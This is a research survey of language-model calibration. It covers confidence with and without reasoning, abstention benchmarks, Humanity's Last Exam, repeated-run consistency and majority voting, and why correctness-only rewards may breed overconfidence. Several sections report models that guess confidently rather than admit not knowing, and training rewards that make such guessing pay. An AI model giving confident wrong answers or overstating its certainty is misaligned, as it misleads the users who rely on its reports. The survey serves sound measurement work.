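Two tests of GPT-5 suggest that most of the benefit of reasoning comes from a moderate amount of it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compared GPT-5's minimal setting, which uses no reasoning tokens, with a moderate setting that uses about 1,000 per question. At the moderate setting, the model's numerical confidence was better calibrated and its verbal hedging was more accurate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the improvement may not reflect better calibration.

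*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent effect. It asked models to estimate quantities, such as health statistics, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time, across all models and effort settings. Models without reasoning were about as overconfident, which suggests that reasoning didn't cause the overconfidence, though it evidently didn't fix it either.

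The most recent models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked both for their confidence before and after solving each problem. The later confidence was often better, but not for Claude on logic problems, where ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The lower AUROC means that Claude's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well after it had worked through the problem. On TriviaQA the two confidences differed much less. The SimpleQA result for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with factual questions suffering, so it would be too simple to say that longer reasoning helps with problems and hurts with facts.

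Whether reasoning improves calibration also depends on which kind of confidence one measures. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the answer probability worse calibrated in most cases. For InternVL3-9B, the ECE of this probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200 on a set of visual mathematics problems. But agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all sixteen comparisons.

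### Having a second copy of the model review the reasoning

If a model's own reasoning makes it too sure, a fresh reader might be more sceptical. Mei and colleagues gave the question, the reasoning and the answer to a new session of the same model, with no memory of the first, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The reviewer could not change the answer. The researchers tried three prompts:

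1. A neutral prompt asked the reviewer to think about the reasoning and give a confidence. The reviewer saw the confidence that the first session had stated.
2. A critical prompt asked it to identify the flaws in the reasoning, again with the earlier confidence in view.
3. A stricter version asked for the flaws but left out the earlier confidence.

The researchers ran this on the three harder sets of questions with o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the neutral prompt made the ECE slightly worse, while both fault-finding prompts improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. Review helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude, which had been the best calibrated of the three, more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90 and 95% nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, though the researchers suggest that some undisclosed detail of Claude's implementation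 may be responsible.

The other two models may have improved only because a reviewer told to look for flaws tends to lower its confidence in everything. This reduces an overconfident model's ECE whether or not the reviewer found the real mistakes. AUROC would distinguish a general drop in confidence from real error detection, since lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged, but the researchers measured only calibration error and accuracy.

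Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler form of review, asking the model to evaluate its confidence in a second turn of the same conversation. This raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551 but improved the calibration of most of the smaller models on FreshQA. The SimpleQA result agrees with what Mei and colleagues found on the same questions when they gave their reviewer a neutral prompt. Asking a model to reconsider its answer about an obscure fact seems to raise its confidence unless the request is specifically to find errors.

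## Current frontier models when they may answer or decline

A model that is unsure of an obscure fact can decline to answer instead of guessing and reporting low confidence. A user can act on "I don't know" without interpreting a number. But declining conveys less than a number would, because it shows only that the model's confidence was below a threshold the user can't see. The open reasoning models that Zeng and colleagues tested in early 2025 almost never declined. Current frontier models vary widely in how often they decline, and the one with the most correct answers does not have the fewest wrong ones.

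### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual knowledge test that subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. An automated agent drew 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It revised or removed ambiguous questions and kept the set hard enough to challenge models from many companies. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models have no search engine or other tools, and are instructed in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

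A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value as not attempted. Two scores follow from these counts:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

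hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The second score is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so it measures what the model does when it doesn't have the answer. Its name is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

The latest results are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest index (67). The index is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, so Fable 5.2 gave 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100. Of the 21 questions per 100 that it didn't get right, it answered 12 wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 57%.

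Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they give at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest index scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that score if it got more than about 66 questions in 100 right, so both Gemini models must fall at or below that number. Compared with Fable 5.2, each gives at least roughly 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and at least 13 fewer right ones. Someone who can check the answers may well prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who can't may prefer Gemini.

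A model with little knowledge can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

The first results, from November 2025, show that high accuracy does not always come with restraint. The table converts these results, and the new one for Fable 5.2, into counts per 100 questions. The last column gives right answers as a share of right and wrong answers together, leaving out partial answers.

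| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Right, when right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (October 2026 version) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 87% |

GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy in 2025, but it answered wrongly, instead of declining, on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or 49 of every 100 questions overall. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but had the best index, 4.8, because it gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

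Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate because it declined so many questions. It therefore made fewer errors than a model with the same knowledge would have made by guessing, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than other models of similar accuracy. When Haiku gave a definite answer, it was right 42% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5, so a user has no more reason to trust Haiku's answers than GPT-5's.

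There is little sign that models have memorised the test. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the questions at launch, and the average index across 86 models differed by no more than 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual way of scoring tests makes guessing the best policy. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and none by declining, so it should always answer, however small p is. OpenAI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always earns zero.

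A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should decline.

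Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 64 under ordinary scoring, but lowers it from 60 to −44 if each wrong answer carries a 3-point penalty, because the 36 expected wrong guesses lose 108 points.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions, so that the best policy doesn't depend on an assumption about how much errors matter. They also want this change made to the main benchmarks. OpenAI says that adding a few separate uncertainty-aware tests is not enough while the main benchmarks still reward lucky guesses.

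Results from two OpenAI models illustrate how accuracy can hide guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

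This comparison shows that the usual scoring doesn't penalise guessing, but not that the scoring caused the guessing. Models learn from training rewards, not from leaderboard scores, so the causal argument depends on developers training or selecting models by the same kind of score. They often do, since an RLVR reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

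Kalai and colleagues separately explain errors that arise earlier, in pretraining. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from patterns in other text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Better scoring would not supply the missing facts, but it would encourage the model to say when it doesn't know them.

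How well the penalty works also depends on how well calibrated the model's confidence is. Suppose a model is 90% confident on questions it gets right half the time. At t = 0.75 it will answer them and lose an average of one point per question.

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, although the prompt doesn't include a number. By that standard, GPT-5 answered too readily. Only 44% of its definite answers were right, so it must have given some that had less than an even chance of being right. Claude 4.5 Haiku must have done the same, despite all the questions it declined. By contrast, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% is not in itself evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that answered 91 questions with an average confidence of 87% would also get about 12 of them wrong. The hallucination rate depends both on how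 well a model judges its chances and on how good a chance it requires before it answers, and separating the two requires asking the model for its confidence.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety compiled Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, mostly from professors and researchers. Each model must give an answer and state its confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks the models by accuracy and lists their calibration error. This is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE.

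When Scale first published results in early 2025, the models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors. Scale's list now has 55 entries, including recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has no calibration error listed. Errors at the top of the list are lower than in 2025, but most remain large.

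As with the ECE, much of the improvement could come from accuracy alone. This error too is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so adding it to the accuracy gives the highest average confidence a model can have had:

| Place on the list | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| 2nd | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
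| 3rd | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| 20th | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| 55th | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |

The first and last models differ by 52 points in accuracy and by 50 in calibration error, which is about what one would expect if their average stated confidence were over 90% for both and one answered more questions correctly. But the second and third models have almost the same accuracy, so the difference between their calibration errors, 20 and 51, must come from their stated confidence. The model in 20th place has a lower calibration error than the one in first, despite having well under half its accuracy. Good calibration on very hard questions is evidently possible to some degree, but greater capability doesn't automatically bring it.

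Scale's selection of questions makes models look worse than they would on a fair sample. A question qualified for review only if several frontier models had failed it or, when it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Even a model that was perfectly calibrated over all expert questions would seem overconfident on questions selected because it had failed them. The bias should be strongest for the models Scale used to filter questions and weaker for newer ones.

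### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Difficulty systematically affects confidence even without such a filter. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a preregistered study, in which the researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. The 11 models, five of them reasoning models, had an average accuracy of 79% and an average confidence 9 points higher. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and on reading questions from a college entrance test, which were easy for them, all but the smallest were underconfident. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

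Because logic problems and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, the researchers designed a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. Official US life tables give the actual probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the models were underconfident.

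The reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the ordinary models, though their guesses were hardly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%). The researchers also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence didn't grow with difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that the model stated the same confidence however hard the question was. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for ordinary ones. Claude Haiku 3, a small ordinary model, had a slope of almost exactly 1, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.05.

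Even without a general tendency towards optimism, a model's confidence will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones if it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. So whether a model looks overconfident on average depends a good deal on which questions the tester picks. Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience use questions chosen for their difficulty, so their results are a poor guide to how confident a model will be about everyday questions.

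These results cover models only up to the generation of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. The researchers analysed only questions for which every model had given a usable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also discarded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", so the study provides little evidence about models that are free to decline.

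### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, but users also ask questions that nobody could answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects such questions from 20 datasets. Some concern things that nobody knows, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as a number needed to solve a mathematics problem. The right response is to point out the problem or ask for clarification.

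Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, where reasoning models receive most of their training. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question) led models to abstain more often but did not solve the problem. The decline fits the incentive argument, because RLVR normally uses problems with a known answer and so gives a model little chance to earn a reward by noticing that a problem can't be solved. But some of the reasoning models had learned by imitation, so the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

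Newer models show that reasoning-trained models can still decline to answer, at least when developers also train them to abstain. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined half of the questions in SimpleQA, and two Gemini 4 models almost never give a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when they lack the right one. However, both benchmarks use questions with known answers. Recognising that one doesn't remember a date is a different ability from recognising that a problem lacks a number needed to solve it, so low hallucination rates don't show whether current reasoning models still fail on the questions in *AbstentionBench*.

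### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though the difference was within the margin of error, and higher than that of any other Claude model. The net scores alone don't show that a user of the newer model would meet more errors.

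OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The gains were largest at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because the flagged cases are unusually prone to error. The comparison between the two models is still informative, but a model can reduce its errors either by getting more claims right or by making fewer claims, and the error count doesn't show which happened.

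## The same question asked many times

A reasoning model's output is partly random, so two runs on the same question can follow different reasoning to different answers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeatedly ran 12 reasoning models and 10 reasoning strategies, found that results still varied at temperature zero, where the software removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues name rounding and server load as likely causes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A small difference in the total can change one token and therefore all the reasoning after it.

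### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures of repeated success have confusingly similar names. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines them, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time, eight independent runs all succeed 43% of the time (0.9^8), and at least one succeeds almost every time. At a 50% success rate, all eight succeed only 0.4% of the time, but at least one succeeds 99.6% of the time. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate eight programs and keep one that passes, so the relevant number is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds. An airline whose software handles each refund once, with nobody checking,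 needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

Researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs by counting groups of those runs. If 6 of 8 runs succeeded, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.54. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.96. A large gap between the measures means that the model can find solutions but doesn't do so consistently. Further training might make those solutions more common, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what training could achieve.

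### Why overall accuracy doesn't determine repeated success

The figure of 43% holds only if the model has a 90% chance of solving each question. If it always solves 90 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 10, its accuracy, pass^8 and pass@8 are all 90%, because repeating a run changes nothing. More generally, pass^k over a set of questions is the average of p^k, where p is the chance of solving a given question. This average is never less than overall accuracy raised to the power k.

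Real systems fall between the two extremes. τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers, introduced pass^k. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the eight-attempt figure would have been about 2%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test. Its 507 tasks require an agent to use business software, for example to change a booking or update an insurance claim. After each attempt, a program checks whether the right records changed and no others did. The researchers ran each task 20 times, resetting the records between attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed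 only about 0.03% of them every time. On the tasks that Opus 5 did not pass every time, its average success rate works out at 36%.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it both passed and failed nearly four tasks in five. The two models differ much more in how often they repeat a success than in average accuracy. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can also change between runs.

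*Bank-World* (2026) found a similar contrast on 25 banking tasks, each attempted eight times with tools. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and 6 of those every time. Repeated attempts don't always help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports that failures in one category recurred across attempts. In that category, 11 of 13 agents had no task they got right on all three attempts.

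### Systematic and varying error

Counting successes doesn't show whether a model that fails repeatedly makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate repeated mistakes from varying ones with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

They average a model's answers to a question over many runs. The bias term measures how far this average is from the right answer, and the variance measures how far individual runs are from the average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

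error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions ÷ sum of error over all questions

The main results use a version based on cross-entropy, but a version based on the Brier score behaves similarly and is easier to calculate by hand. It gives the option a model chose a 1 and the others a 0, then adds up the squared differences from the right answer. A wrong choice therefore has an error of 2. For a question with four options, of which A is right, some possible results are:

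| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B, C and D a third of the time each | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model with the highest incoherence here is also by far the most accurate. High incoherence means that when a model makes an error, another run would often avoid it, not that the model makes many errors.

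Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. For tasks requiring a single answer, they used multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For long tasks with tools, they used SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in software, and recorded which of the software's tests passed after each attempt. They ran each question or task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they also used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt across runs, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

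### Longer reasoning and larger models

Models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions, both on single answers and on software tasks. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

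This comparison controls for differences between questions, but doesn't show that extra reasoning makes a model inconsistent. A run that goes wrong early may be long because the model is trying to recover. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run therefore seems to be a useful warning that another run might give a different answer, but the evidence that length causes the inconsistency is weak.

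Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence rose with model size or stayed about the same, because bias fell faster than variance. This last trend was noisy, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of very capable AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments provide little evidence about this, because they chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training objectives for those tasks were not badly specified. A badly specified objective is what would produce a consistent wrong goal, and they acknowledge that bias could come to dominate in that case.

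### Agents on repeated and reworded tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton, measured consistency alongside other kinds of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. All their results concern long tasks with tools: 165 research tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures in four groups:

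| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types and order of actions, and cost across identical runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions, against normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence after the task, against whether it succeeded |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the consequences were |

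In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency averaged over both tests ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs of a task scores 0.36 on that task. The score can't reach zero, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2.

An agent can also be highly consistent because it keeps failing. Princeton's *Benchmark* page shows that on GAIA alone, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest of any agent.

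The team's earlier announcement, *New Paper*, gave a lower range of 30% to 75%, but the original formula assigned zero to any task whose five outcomes weren't all the same. Those figures are best read as the share of tasks where all five outcomes matched. The team has since corrected the formula, added newer models and fixed several faults in the GAIA test.

Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Reasoning models were more reliable overall than ordinary models, though not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. That comparison somewhat disadvantages reasoning models, because the researchers set ordinary models to temperature zero but could not do so for reasoning models.

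GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words, to test how sensitive the agents were to wording. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the rewritten instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the agents. For GPT-5.2, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a prompt robustness of 0.87, so rewording lowered accuracy to about 53%. Several models lost more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a very different web search. Agents generally handled failed tools and changed data formats better than rewording. Some of the loss from rewording may have occurred because GPT-4o's rewrites dropped or blurred a detail.

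Newer models were better calibrated, especially Claude models, but their discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separated successes from failures, was not always better. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and it got worse in some recent models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but every agent was still overconfident. Discarding the least confident results there worked modestly better than discarding results at random for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and no better for the others.

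### How much a test score moves

A model's overall score varies much less than its individual answers, since changes on different questions partly cancel out. The score varies more when there are fewer questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on three sets of single-answer mathematics problems. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more right answer raises the score by over three percentage points.

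The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure seems too high. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 30 problems and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and any other set of chances gives a smaller figure. The 15 points may instead be the difference between high and low scores. Even 5 points is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models tested once each.

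*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports a standard deviation over eight runs of below 5% on AIME, below 2% on GPQA and below 0.5% on other tests. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, drew new questions 20 times, and about 95% of the variation in scores was shared across the draws. A stable score is good evidence about a model's average ability, but the model may still get different questions right on each run.

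### When agreement is evidence

If a model's answers vary when it is unsure, agreement between runs can serve as a measure of confidence. On the 842 questions discussed earlier, agreement had the best Brier score of the three confidence measures compared. Repeated runs also allow a majority vote, which returns the most common answer.

Voting helps when the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below half. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. With enough runs, the right answer will almost certainly win. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time, and more votes lower that figure further.

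*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often voting does harm with small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with single answers. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for one model and 65.7% for another (cited in Althoubi, 2026, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*). These figures don't show that overall accuracy fell, because voting can do harm on most questions and still raise the average. If a model has a 20% chance on six questions and a 60% chance on four, a very large vote could reduce the six to zero and raise the four to 100%, which would lift average accuracy from 36% to 40%. The paper also tried to predict which questions voting would harm, using agreement and the spread of token probabilities, but neither worked.

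Althoubi tested whether reasoning itself makes a model repeat its errors. He ran two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off, eight times per question on five sets of questions with single answers. Two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, the match rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond. The increase remained when he compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the cause isn't just that reasoning leaves harder questions unsolved.

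Voting remained useful because reasoning also reduced the average share of questions that the model got right less than half the time, from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, a majority vote over eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set.

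Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning, so their results do not necessarily conflict. A model could give fewer different answers when it reasons than when it doesn't, even if its answers vary most when it reasons longest.

High agreement can be misleading when errors repeat. Althoubi cites a test in which GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where its agreement exceeded 0.8, although the exact model versions were not recorded. In the same project, reordering the options reduced the majority answer's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. A plain majority vote can't correct for this because it only counts answers. Another project he cites used semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers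 differ in meaning, to detect errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that every sample repeated.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though someone who didn't know which model was best might still have gained from the vote. Reading a model's provisional answer several times during one chain of thought gives even weaker evidence. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that all the readings share the same earlier reasoning and any mistake in it.

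All of this evidence on voting concerns single answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

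## Why rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident

A majority vote can't remove an error that a model makes on every run, and such an error does the most damage when the model also assigns it high confidence. RLVR rewards correct final answers, and researchers have proposed three ways this could produce unwarranted confidence. One is that the reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a confident error receives the same reward as a hesitant one. Another is that training concentrates a model's probability on a few rollouts. The third is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which distorts training when the model has to predict chance outcomes. These explanations apply to different situations, but researchers sometimes cite evidence for one in support of another.

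### A reward that doesn't depend on confidence

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, but one always states 60% confidence and the other always states 99%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.39, but a 0-or-1 reward gives both 60 points. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this training objective discourages confident errors.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the same reward encourages guessing. Suppose a model writes 16 rollouts on a question it can't answer. It says "I don't know" in eight and guesses in the other eight, and one guess happens to be right. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 rollouts −0.26. The average advantage is therefore +0.26 for guesses and −0.26 for admissions of ignorance, so the update makes guessing more common.

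This explains why RLVR doesn't correct overconfidence, but not why confidence should rise. Without a penalty, stated confidence can drift either way. It rose to near-certainty in the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, but Zeng and colleagues' figures suggest that it fell by about 20 points when R1-Distill-Qwen was trained with reinforcement learning.

One reason stated confidence can drift upward is that correct rollouts tend to express more confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in half its rollouts, where it is right 80% of the time, and 70% in the other half, where it is right 60% of the time. If training removed all the wrong rollouts and kept the correct ones in the same proportions, average confidence would rise from 82.5% to 84.3%, even though the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Accuracy would rise much further, from 70% to 100%, so the model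 would end up underconfident on these questions. The drift makes the model overconfident only if it carries over to questions on which accuracy hasn't improved.

### Confidence measured during training

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics. They used the model in its non-thinking mode, which omits the long chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME problems, its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also report that the positive calibration error, the part of ECE due to overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Although they present this as an AIME result, the same two numbers appear in their main results as averages over five sets of problems:

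| Average over five sets | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based confidence, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token-based confidence, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
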